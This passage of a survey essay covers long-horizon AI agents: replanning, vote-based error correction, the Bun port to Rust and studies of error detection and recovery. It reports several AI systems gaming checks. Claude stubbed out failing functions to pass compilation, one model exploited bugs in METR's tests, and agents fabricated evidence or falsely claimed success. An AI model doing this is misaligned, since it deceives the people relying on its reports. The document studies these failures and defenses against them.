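The paper proves that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad. If the score ranks action $a$ above action $b$, one can build a world in which $a$ leads to a dead end with no reward, while $b$ leads to an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping several candidate paths at once (beam search) doesn't help, since with enough high-scoring dead ends the agent discards the good path at the first step.

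The experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The agent could see all the links, and a path to the answer always existed, so missing information could not have caused the failures. The experiments compared four ways of choosing the next link, all with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth, called FLARE, simulates several possible futures three steps deep and has a language model rate them. It uses the ratings to choose the first step, takes only that step and then plans again, much like receding-horizon control.

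| Method | Fell for a planted trap at step 1 | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The one-step agent saw its true position after every move and could choose freely from there, but it recovered from only about one error in twenty. When the experimenters forced a correct first step, all the strategies did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all failed. The early choice therefore mattered more than anything the agent did afterwards. FLARE recovered more than five times as often as the one-step agent, but in fewer than a third of cases, and it used about 21,000 tokens per question.

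The proof is limited evidence about real models because it assumes that the score ignores later consequences. A model that accounted for them when judging the next step could be greedy and still choose well. Whether current models account for them is an empirical question, and these experiments used models from 2024 with short reasoning. The proof's construction also defeats a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, if the dead end lies one step beyond that range.

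On ALFWorld, FLARE raised ReAct's success from 61.3% to 77.8%. Tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, which suggests that replanning after each action helps, although FLARE also differed in other ways. But an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4% with no explicit search at run time. Training can apparently teach a model to take much of the future into account.

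### Failure, surprise and fixed intervals

Replanning only on failure uses the fewest calls. The agent keeps to its plan until an action fails or a checker rejects the plan, so a good plan needs no extra calls. GAVEL's results suggest first making the fixes that follow directly from the error message, then asking the model only about the rest. The rule misses errors that don't block the agent, as when the agent that renamed its own account to "Alex Turner" was able to do so.

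Replanning on surprise catches more of these. Before acting, the agent states what it expects to observe, as AdaPlanner does with its tests, and replans if the observation differs. This requires predictions specific enough for an observation to contradict, such as "the agent is holding the lettuce" rather than "the search went well."

Several methods for robots replan when the policy is uncertain, as indicated by low confidence or disagreement between overlapping action chunks. Goyal objects that these signals measure the policy's confidence in its output, not whether an error will grow. Goyal trained a predictor on camera images and the robot's position readings to recognise states where errors would grow in open loop. Given one state where errors grow and one where they shrink, it ranked the two correctly 63% to 94% of the time across the demonstration and rollout data with enough examples.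 It was less consistent at predicting what would happen if the policy replanned. A robot might therefore recognise where open-loop execution is risky without knowing whether replanning would help.

Surprise has a blind spot of its own, because a bad plan can go exactly as predicted. The hiker who took the gully was always where they expected to be. Some replanning at fixed intervals is therefore useful even when nothing has gone wrong, provided that the new plan uses new information or looks further ahead. How often depends on what it costs. Suppose replanning costs as much as $c$ steps of work, and at each step the agent makes a hidden error with chance $e$ that wastes all its work until the next replan. If the agent replans every $n$ steps, an error wastes about $n/2$ steps on average, and the total cost per step is

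$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{e\,n}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad n = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{e}}$$

With $c = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, the agent should replan about every 14 steps, for an overhead of 14%. Replanning at every step would double the work. An agent that makes hidden errors a hundred times less often should replan only ten times less often. $e$ counts only errors that neither a failure nor a surprise would reveal, so an agent with better tests can go longer between replans.

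If replanning takes almost no time, even a small benefit justifies it. GAVEL reorders the remaining tasks after finishing each one, which takes 17 milliseconds per instruction and shortened the robot's route by about 2%. But if each new plan can introduce a lasting error, $c$ should include the expected damage as well as the computing time. The best interval between replans can then be longer for a robot with a badly trained policy than its computing time would suggest.

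## Splitting a long task into steps that can be checked

How often an agent needs to replan depends on how many of its errors go undetected. Checking after every step catches more of them, and if each check takes little compute, the agent can discard a bad step before later steps build on it. An unreliable agent can then finish a very long task, because repeated checks increase the reliability of each step much faster than they increase the compute it needs.

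### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Language models that write out the whole solution in one go do well up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but almost always fail with more.

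MAKER makes several fresh, independent model calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. When one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, MAKER accepts it and passes the new position to the calls for the next move.

The system discards answers that have the wrong format or run past 750 tokens. Long answers tend to come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers and about 1 in 10 for answers longer than 700 tokens. With $k = 3$ and gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

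### Why voting works so well

Suppose each call gives the right answer with chance $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. (This is the worst case, since wrong answers that differ split their votes.) Voting stops when one answer is $k$ votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after $n$ wrong votes, so that it has $n + k$ votes itself. The probability of that sequence is $p^{n+k}(1-p)^n$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^n(1-p)^{n+k}$. The sequence that ends well is therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

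$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and a task of $N$ steps succeeds with this chance raised to the power $N$. At $p = 0.99$, the odds that a single call is right are 99 to 1, and every extra vote of required lead multiplies them by 99.

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of a wrong step | Success over 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
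| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from $k = 3$ to $k = 4$ votes takes a third more calls, and the whole task goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so at this accuracy, increasing the lead by one vote is enough for a task 99 times as long. Meyerson and colleagues chose $k = 3$ to get a 95% chance of success, which implies that their model erred on fewer than about 0.4% of calls.

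Voting requires many votes when the model is weak. At $p = 0.6$, a 90% chance of finishing the puzzle requires a lead of 40 votes, which takes about 200 votes per move. If $p$ is below one half and the errors all agree, voting makes the result worse.

The steps also have to be small. A model that gets 99% of moves right would write out 1,000 moves without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts, so repeated attempts would hardly ever produce two matching correct answers.

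### What MAKER takes for granted

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every step is about equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. But that sample covers only 1% of the puzzle, so it could easily miss a few unusually hard moves. The puzzle had at least one such move, number 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting even though it followed the same rule as every other move.

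A single step like that can make the whole task fail. Suppose that on one move the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With $k = 3$ the vote picks the right answer only 23% of the time, so the whole task can't succeed more often than that, however reliable the other million moves are. With $k = 4$ this limit drops to 16%. Discarding long and badly formatted answers helped mainly because it removed some of these shared errors.

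MAKER also needs somebody to split the task and supply the strategy. Each call followed a fixed rule: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A short program can do this without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the puzzle as a test of whether models can follow instructions over a long run, not whether they can find a plan.

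Finally, the state that one step passes to the next has to be small enough to hand over in full. For the puzzle, the state is a list of 20 numbers on three pegs. A software project's state includes the code, the reasons for past decisions and what other people expect the program to do, and nobody can write all of that into a prompt.

Voting on whole tasks seems to help much less. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts at the same task reliably raised success. This was partly because the agents couldn't reliably tell which of their attempts had worked.

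### Tests instead of votes

A software test can do the same job as a vote, often for less. Suppose a test passes every correct step but also passes a share $m$ of the wrong ones, and the agent retries until the test passes. The odds that an accepted step is right are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1}{m}$$

At $p = 0.99$, a test that misses one error in 100 gives odds of 9,900 to 1 that an accepted step is correct. These odds are slightly better than those from voting with $k = 2$, and testing needs only 1.01 attempts per step on average. It raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error from 0.004% to 90%.

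Misses are much more harmful than false alarms, because rejecting correct work leads to extra attempts, while accepting wrong work lets the error affect everything that follows. The value of $m$ also differs between kinds of error. A test suite may catch nearly all errors in a program's output but none that make the program slow, and retrying doesn't help with errors of the second kind.

### Porting Bun to another language

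Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the translation took 11 days. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the model usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account isn't independent. However, the software developer Willison (2026) found evidence, described on his blog, that the Rust version is running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

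The work proceeded as a series of queues, each with its own check:

1. Claude wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
2. For each file, one copy of Claude translated, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections.
3. The Rust compiler then found about 16,000 errors. Claude sorted these by component and worked through them.
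4. Once the program ran, the failing tests became the next queue. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.
5. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms. On one of them, the suite had 60,624 tests that made about 1.4 million individual checks.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for this. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation, and the old code showed the correct behavior for almost everything the tests didn't cover. The reviewers also caught bugs that the compiler didn't, including one where the new code released memory that another library was still using.

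The port still had bugs after it passed the full suite. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one assertion also did some necessary work. Rust drops such assertions from release builds, so the work was done only in debug builds. In another case, Claude left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. That cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

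The tests had missed errors before the port, too. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that are gone in the Rust version. After the merge, his team began feeding Bun's parsers random input around the clock, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 more fixes. At least one test failure was a false alarm. The test expected the program to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the new version could read it.

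### How much does checkability matter?

Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AIs had a 50% time horizon about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. It had earlier expected a factor of about 4, but came to consider one well above 100 plausible. Its explanation is that an agent can build a test suite and then put a lot of work into improving the program against it, so a bad decision along the way rarely makes the whole task fail.

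Easy checking also helps developers train the models. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that AI can practise a task if it can restart it, attempt it many times and have a program score each attempt. Redwood Research tried to separate the effect of this training from the effect of checking during the work. It compared three kinds of task: those an agent can check for itself, those developers can score in training but the agent can't check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seemed to drop most between the first kind and the second. If so, being able to check during the work matters more than having trained with the check.

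An easy check isn't enough when the task needs ideas. In Redwood Research's trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, but that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and at choosing between them. These figures are rough estimates from a few runs. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of current models' weaknesses.

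A commenter under Redwood Research's post suggested instead that a large team of people who each spent only a few days on such a project could probably finish it, by picking a failing test, fixing it and checking that nothing else broke. On that measure the horizon might be a few days or a week, and the post's writer agreed that this was reasonably likely. This reading supports the replanning argument for tasks that split well, because they are really many short tasks. It also means that success on them is weak evidence about long tasks that don't split.

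### Correct parts and a correct whole

Checking each step separately doesn't show whether the whole plan stays within a limit such as a budget. For example, a traveller with 1,000 dollars for a trip might plan to spend 400 on flights, 400 on hotels and 300 on meals. Each price is reasonable, but the total is 100 dollars over budget.

In the TravelPlanner benchmark, agents plan a trip of several days under up to 13 constraints. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), eight are common sense, such as not repeating restaurants, and five come from the user, such as the budget. A plan is valid only if it meets all of them. Albayaydh and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced valid plans for 0.6% of requests and later reasoning models for about 10%. The best figure rose to about 65% when external programs verified the plans.

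Newer models do much better without such help. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, from a site that collects published results, lists GPT-5-Chat at 38.7% on its own and 59.3% inside the best system built around it. The gap between meeting individual constraints and meeting all of them is clearest in Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner Medium*, which covers medium-difficulty requests. The fourth column below shows how many plans would meet all eight common-sense constraints if each constraint failed independently at the average rate.

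| Method | Common-sense constraints met | Plans meeting all eight | Expected if independent | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.4% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| EvoAgent | 76.3% | 16.7% | 11% | 3.3% |
| PMC | 86.7% | 25.0% | 32% | 20.0% |
| Behavior Forest | 98.5% | 95.0% | 89% | 93.3% |

EvoAgent met three quarters of the common-sense constraints, but only one in 30 of its plans was valid. Ordinary error compounding explains most of that gap, since the observed and expected columns are fairly close. Behavior Forest, from *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026), closed nearly all of the gap by getting almost every constraint right. The samples are small (the percentages are consistent with 60 plans per method), and harder requests remain difficult. On requests with five or more constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* reports 36.8% for its own method and 2.1% for ReAct. On a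 newer test, Wizwand's *Interactive Agent Task on TRIP-Bench Overall* lists GPT-5.2 at 45 under a loose standard of success and 18.5 under a strict one.

One remedy is to check the constraints as the plan grows. The method in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) turns each constraint into a condition that it must certify before the plan can advance. This catches a violation as soon as it occurs, but a plan can go wrong before it violates any constraint. For example, a travel plan can pass its budget check every day until the last night, when the money left won't cover any hotel.

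### Someone has to choose the split

The port of Bun shows how a sensible split can go wrong. Translating file by file worked because each Zig file had a Rust counterpart. But Sumner also wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 separately compiled components, and the old code had never had such boundaries. Many components turned out to depend on each other in circles, which the agents could not see while checking files one at a time. The 16,000 compiler errors appeared only after Claude had worked out where the code causing these circles belonged and moved it.

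Models can propose splits themselves. In a preliminary experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, some agents split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposed splits, and the system repeated this on the parts. It solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to split a multiplication, and a bad split is easy to recognise because it immediately gives a wrong answer. For a company's strategy or a research programme, nobody can judge with much confidence which split is right, and a mistake may not show until the parts have to fit together.

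### Passing the check without doing the work

When Sumner asked Claude to get every component to compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted them, and the error count fell. He noticed that Claude was writing long comments to justify its workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to defend it. The behaviour stopped after a few hours. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a similar way when it exploited bugs in METR's tests, but there the agent was gaming the measurement itself.

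Retrying makes this more likely even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose an agent can't do a step, and the test misses one wrong answer in 20. If the agent submits 50 different wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The formula for tests assumed that the agent usually gets the step right, so that most accepted answers are correct, but when the agent can't do the step, every accepted answer is wrong.

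A step that passed on the fiftieth attempt therefore deserves much less trust than one that passed on the first. Developers can limit attempts, or hide some tests from the agent and run them only at the end. Separating the worker from the checker helps too. Bun's reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running before he merged the code.

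## Whether agents notice and repair their mistakes

In the Bun port, the compiler, tests and reviewers caught thousands of errors because Sumner had set them up in advance. On many other tasks, an agent sees only the ordinary results of its own actions. To recover from a mistake, it has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and repair the damage.

The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" failed to detect its mistake. To recover, it would have had to notice that its question had gone to somebody else, trace the confusion to the renaming, change the name back and ask the real Turner.

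### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues used that run only as an illustration. They studied 95 failed runs of six older multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Most of the tasks were questions that required web searches, files or code. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the whole log and recorded the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure.

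In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of all runs, the error was a wrong decision made despite adequate information. In 26%, it was a fabrication, such as reporting a search that the agent never did.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents had the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

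An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). None of the responses fully removed the error, and four partly removed it. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have made the same error again.

The finding that no response removed the error is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs and Claude had to pick an error whose effects reached the failure. An error that the agents fully repaired could not qualify. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the one human labellers had blamed, the agents had repaired the earlier error and failed because of another.

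In about 16 of the 95 runs, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written, typically after the model provider's content filter blocked a call. Nobody has checked Claude's annotations against human ones on the same questions, although the error it chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs.

### Successful runs contain errors too

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, collected 1,794 runs, both successful and failed, of command-line coding agents using seven models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people checked and finalised each one. Agents made and recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs.

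Every failed run contained a decisive error, so about 1,617 runs contained errors in total. About 27% of those runs succeeded anyway. The recovery rate per error is probably higher, because one run can contain several errors and agents also fix some errors in runs that later fail.

Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. This supports the idea that using feedback matters more than receiving it, though the comparison exaggerates the difference. It counts responses at any step of a successful run, but in failed runs it counts only those made before the error became unrecoverable, which happened at a median of about step 12 in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

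Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Once recovery was impossible, only 18% of agents soon gave up. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem, and those runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually once recovery was impossible.

### How long errors stay hidden

In one of these runs, a GPT-5 agent tried to enter a project's folder with a command that failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project's repository.

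Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, measured such delays in agents that operate a desktop computer. They linked tasks across several applications, such as email, a calendar and a shop, so that later steps depended on earlier results. People annotated 619 failures by six agents. The median error became explicit 17 steps after it occurred. Of the 602 errors that became explicit during the run, 60% did so only at the final step. Planning errors and misreading the screen caused 57% of the failures, while wrong clicks and similar slips caused 19%.

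To test recovery, Hu and colleagues replayed each failed run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error. They also repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The same agent then took over with the recorded history and up to 100 more steps, but no warning that anything was wrong. The table shows how often it completed the task in at least one of three attempts, and how often it noticed a problem in the earlier work.

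| Agent | 0 steps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 18.9% | 16–32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 0% | 19–44% |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 9.1% | 8–19% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 22–33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14–26% |
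| OpenCUA-72B | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14–26% |

From a clean start, GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the original, unlinked tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69%. These figures don't show how much an inherited error lowers the success rate, because the linked tasks are harder and each agent took over only tasks it had already failed. A fair comparison would rerun the same failed tasks from the start. Claude Opus 4.8's rates at three depths each appear to come from one success in perhaps 13 to 22 cases.

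Success does not fall steadily with depth, but the later columns include only errors that stayed hidden long enough to be tested at those depths. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop between 20 and 25 steps to the agents' limited memory. The agents see only their last 20 screenshots, so by then they have lost the one from the original mistake and may notice that something is wrong without being able to see how it began.

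Noticing a problem helped surprisingly little. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed a problem passed the task's automatic verifier 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. This verifier appears more lenient than the scoring in the table. The measure of noticing is also crude. An agent counts as aware if it questions the earlier work in its first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, even if it suspects the wrong thing, and an agent that finds the error only later counts as unaware.

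### Where errors become final

An error may become visible at a different step from the one where the agent lost its chance to avoid it. Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, looked for both steps in 112 failed runs of a travel-planning test, in which an agent looks up transport, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. In 27 runs, a value in the itinerary contradicted what the agent's tools had returned. Each time, the agent had found the correct value earlier and wrote the wrong one only when it assembled the final plan.

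The point of no return in a failed run was measured as the largest $k$ for which a fixed model, continuing from the run's first $k$ steps, could still meet the requirement the run had broken. This point was found in 20 cases. It was in the middle of the run in 14 of them, at the first step in 4 and at the last step in 2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier steps make the final mistake unavoidable. That seems too strong for the 27 copying errors, since the correct value was still in the log and a more careful agent could have used it. But the order they describe agrees with Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, where the median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

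Locating the step that caused a failure is hard even with the whole log. A single continuation with Claude Opus 4.5 came within one step of the majority result from repeated attempts only 63% of the time. AgentDebug, an existing diagnostic method, identified the first step as the cause in 60% of 874 cases.

However, agents may not need to locate an error precisely to repair it. Another method, also called PIVOT, has the agent write a plan, regularly compare it with what its tools return, revise the part that no longer holds, and check the final answer against the request. On the travel test, removing the comparison stage, which locates the error, lowered scores by 4.2 points on average across five models. Removing the revision stage lowered them by 10.8 points, and removing the final check lowered them by 13.3.

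### Can a model correct itself?

Jie Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models gain little from reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback. A reviewer with the same information and tendencies as the model that did the work is likely to repeat its mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still counts Huang and colleagues' finding among the field's most consequential.

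PIVOT's results show when self-review can help. In one condition the agent judged its own work, and in the other it received feedback from the test's scoring program on which requirements it had missed, but not on how to meet them. The scores below are percentages, and the version without review uses the ReAct format.

| Test | Model | No review | Judges its own work | Told what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
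| Travel planning | Qwen3-235B | 28.3 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Travel planning | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping | Qwen3-235B | 10.8 | 20.0 | 76.7 |
| Shopping | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.8 | 55.8 | 98.3 |
| General questions (GAIA) | Qwen3-235B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| General questions (GAIA) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.0 | 64.8 | 71.5 |

Self-review beat no review in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the agent could check its plan against prices and timetables that its tools had returned, which are outside information even if nobody grades the work. Some of the gain comes from writing a plan first. By default, the models did all their thinking on the first turn and almost none while writing the final plan, and a larger thinking budget did not change the scores consistently.

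The last column is an upper bound, because the scoring program that gives the feedback also grades the result, but it helps show which skill an agent lacks. In the shopping test, Claude Opus 4.6 could fix nearly all its mistakes once it knew what they were, so its main weakness was detecting them. For Qwen3-235B on travel planning, feedback added almost nothing beyond self-review, so repair was probably the harder part. On the general questions, agents usually fail because they never found the evidence they needed, so neither review nor feedback gives them anything to repair from.

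Knowing about an error helped much more in the shopping test than in CUA-Recovery. One reason is that the shopping feedback named the missed requirement, whereas an agent in CUA-Recovery may only suspect that something is wrong. Another reason is that correcting a shopping plan is easier than finding and reversing wrong entries spread across several applications.

### What training adds

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 recoveries. To collect them, they started the model from a damaged state and told it where the error was, giving more detailed hints if it failed. When a continuation completed the task, they deleted the hint and trained on the rest. As a control, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs. The first three columns below are averages over the six depths.

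| Training data | Noticed a problem | Partial credit | Full recovery | Original tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on recoveries improved detection and partial repair much more than full recovery, which stayed below 2%. It also improved performance from a clean start, which suggests that ordinary runs require recovery too, as expected if agents keep drifting into situations that good examples leave out. The gain extended to web tasks outside the training environment, where success rose from 24.1% to 34.9%, compared with 28.4% for the control.

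Some models already have repair skills that they rarely use without a prompt. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) had an agent go off course from a chosen point in a successful run and tested whether it could return the computer to its state at that point. To check for hidden differences, they then replayed the rest of the successful run to see whether it still worked. Agents rarely went back on their own. Giving them the target state and telling them to restore it raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, and by more for general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Models trained specifically for computer use improved much less, perhaps because their training consisted mostly of runs that only moved forward.

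The uninstructed agents had no reason to restore that exact state, and they may have had other ways to fix the error. In complete tasks, explicit recovery also helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, with only two runs per setting. A bad repair can also cause new errors. One agent restored a presentation almost correctly but left the cursor over the right-align button, then clicked it without first selecting the text.

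### What independent judges add

Wang and colleagues estimated with hindsight that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have caught 74% of their failures. Zhao and colleagues tested a judge without hindsight by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run and predict whether the run was already unrecoverable. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the unrecoverable runs when it knew just the task's name, and 29% when it also had the requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the run became unrecoverable. Used as a test in the previous section's sense, it misses about 71% of errors, so rejecting the work it flags would multiply the odds that accepted work is right by only about 1.4.

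Judges can also harm good work. SE-Agent, another refinement method in PIVOT's comparison, uses a critic to flag mistakes. As the underlying model got stronger, the share of the critic's alarms that were correct fell from 99% to 49%. This drop is hard to avoid if the critic stays equally strict, because a better agent leaves fewer real errors to find. With Claude Opus 4.6, 40 of the critic's 95 false alarms led to changes that lowered the score.

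A correct alarm helps only if it changes what the agent does. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when coding agents misbehave and sends them instructions for correcting it. In a sample of the runs that still didn't recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the instructions (37%). A judge that can stop a run or block an action doesn't rely on the agent following instructions, but its false alarms do more harm.

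## Missing signals and steps that cannot be undone

In most of the failed runs just described, the log contained evidence of the error, but the agents did not use it. Paying closer attention would not help on a task that gives no useful feedback until the end. It also does not help much when an agent notices its mistake immediately but cannot undo it.

### A spam filter that never learns whether it was right

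Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker gets some feedback but never sees how well it did. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates it with a spam filter that answers "spam", "not spam" or "don't know" for each email. A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1. "Don't know" always incurs a loss of $c$, but the filter then receives the correct label, as if it had paid a person to read the email.

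| Answer | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback if spam | Feedback if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| "Don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | "it was spam" | "it was not spam" |

The filter is given this table but not the emails, which an opponent has chosen in advance. Its regret after $T$ emails is its total loss minus the loss from always giving the single answer that was best in hindsight. The lowest regret it can guarantee depends on the loss from asking. The last column below gives the rough size of that regret for a million emails, ignoring constants and logarithms in the middle two rows.

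| Price of asking | Class of game | Regret grows like | For a million emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0$ | trivial | 0 | 0 |
| $0 < c \leq 1/2$ | easy | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| $c > 1/2$ | hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| asking is impossible | hopeless | $T$ | 500,000 |

The last row follows from a simple example. If the emails are either all spam or all not spam, with equal probability, a filter that gets no feedback misclassifies half of them on average, whatever rule it follows. Giving the best single answer for every email produces no errors.

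When $c$ is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best answer, because the better of the two guesses is wrong at most half the time. The filter therefore asks only to learn the share of spam. Asking about $m$ emails at random moments adds loss on the order of $m$ and leaves the filter's estimate off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which can add about that much loss on each of the $T$ emails. The sum $m + T/\sqrt{m}$ is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, and the total added loss is then also proportional to $T^{2/3}$.

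When $c$ is below 1/2, asking is sometimes the best answer. If 45% of emails are spam and $c = 0.3$, asking has a lower expected loss than either guess. Whenever guessing and asking are about equally good, the filter can ask and get the information with almost no extra expected loss.

Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, proved that nearly every game with finitely many actions and outcomes falls into one of these four classes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the proof for the remaining games, which include the spam filter with $c$ exactly 1/2. No class has regret that grows at a rate between $T^{2/3}$ and $T$. The average regret per decision shrinks towards zero if some combination of actions reveals which of two answers is better, even if those actions incur large losses, and otherwise it never shrinks.

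Setting prices in a shop is a problem in the hard class. The shop sees only whether each customer bought, not how much more the customer would have paid. To compare two prices that are far apart, it has to try prices it already suspects are bad.

These results assume that the same decision comes up many times and that a mistake has no effect on later rounds. Neither is true of most long tasks. For example, a wrong belief about a database can ruin the next thousand steps, unlike a wrong spam label, which doesn't affect later emails.

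### Tools that fail silently

The GPT-5 agent that built a website in the wrong folder was briefly like a filter that gets no feedback, because its command had failed silently. But it could have checked its location in one step by printing the current folder.

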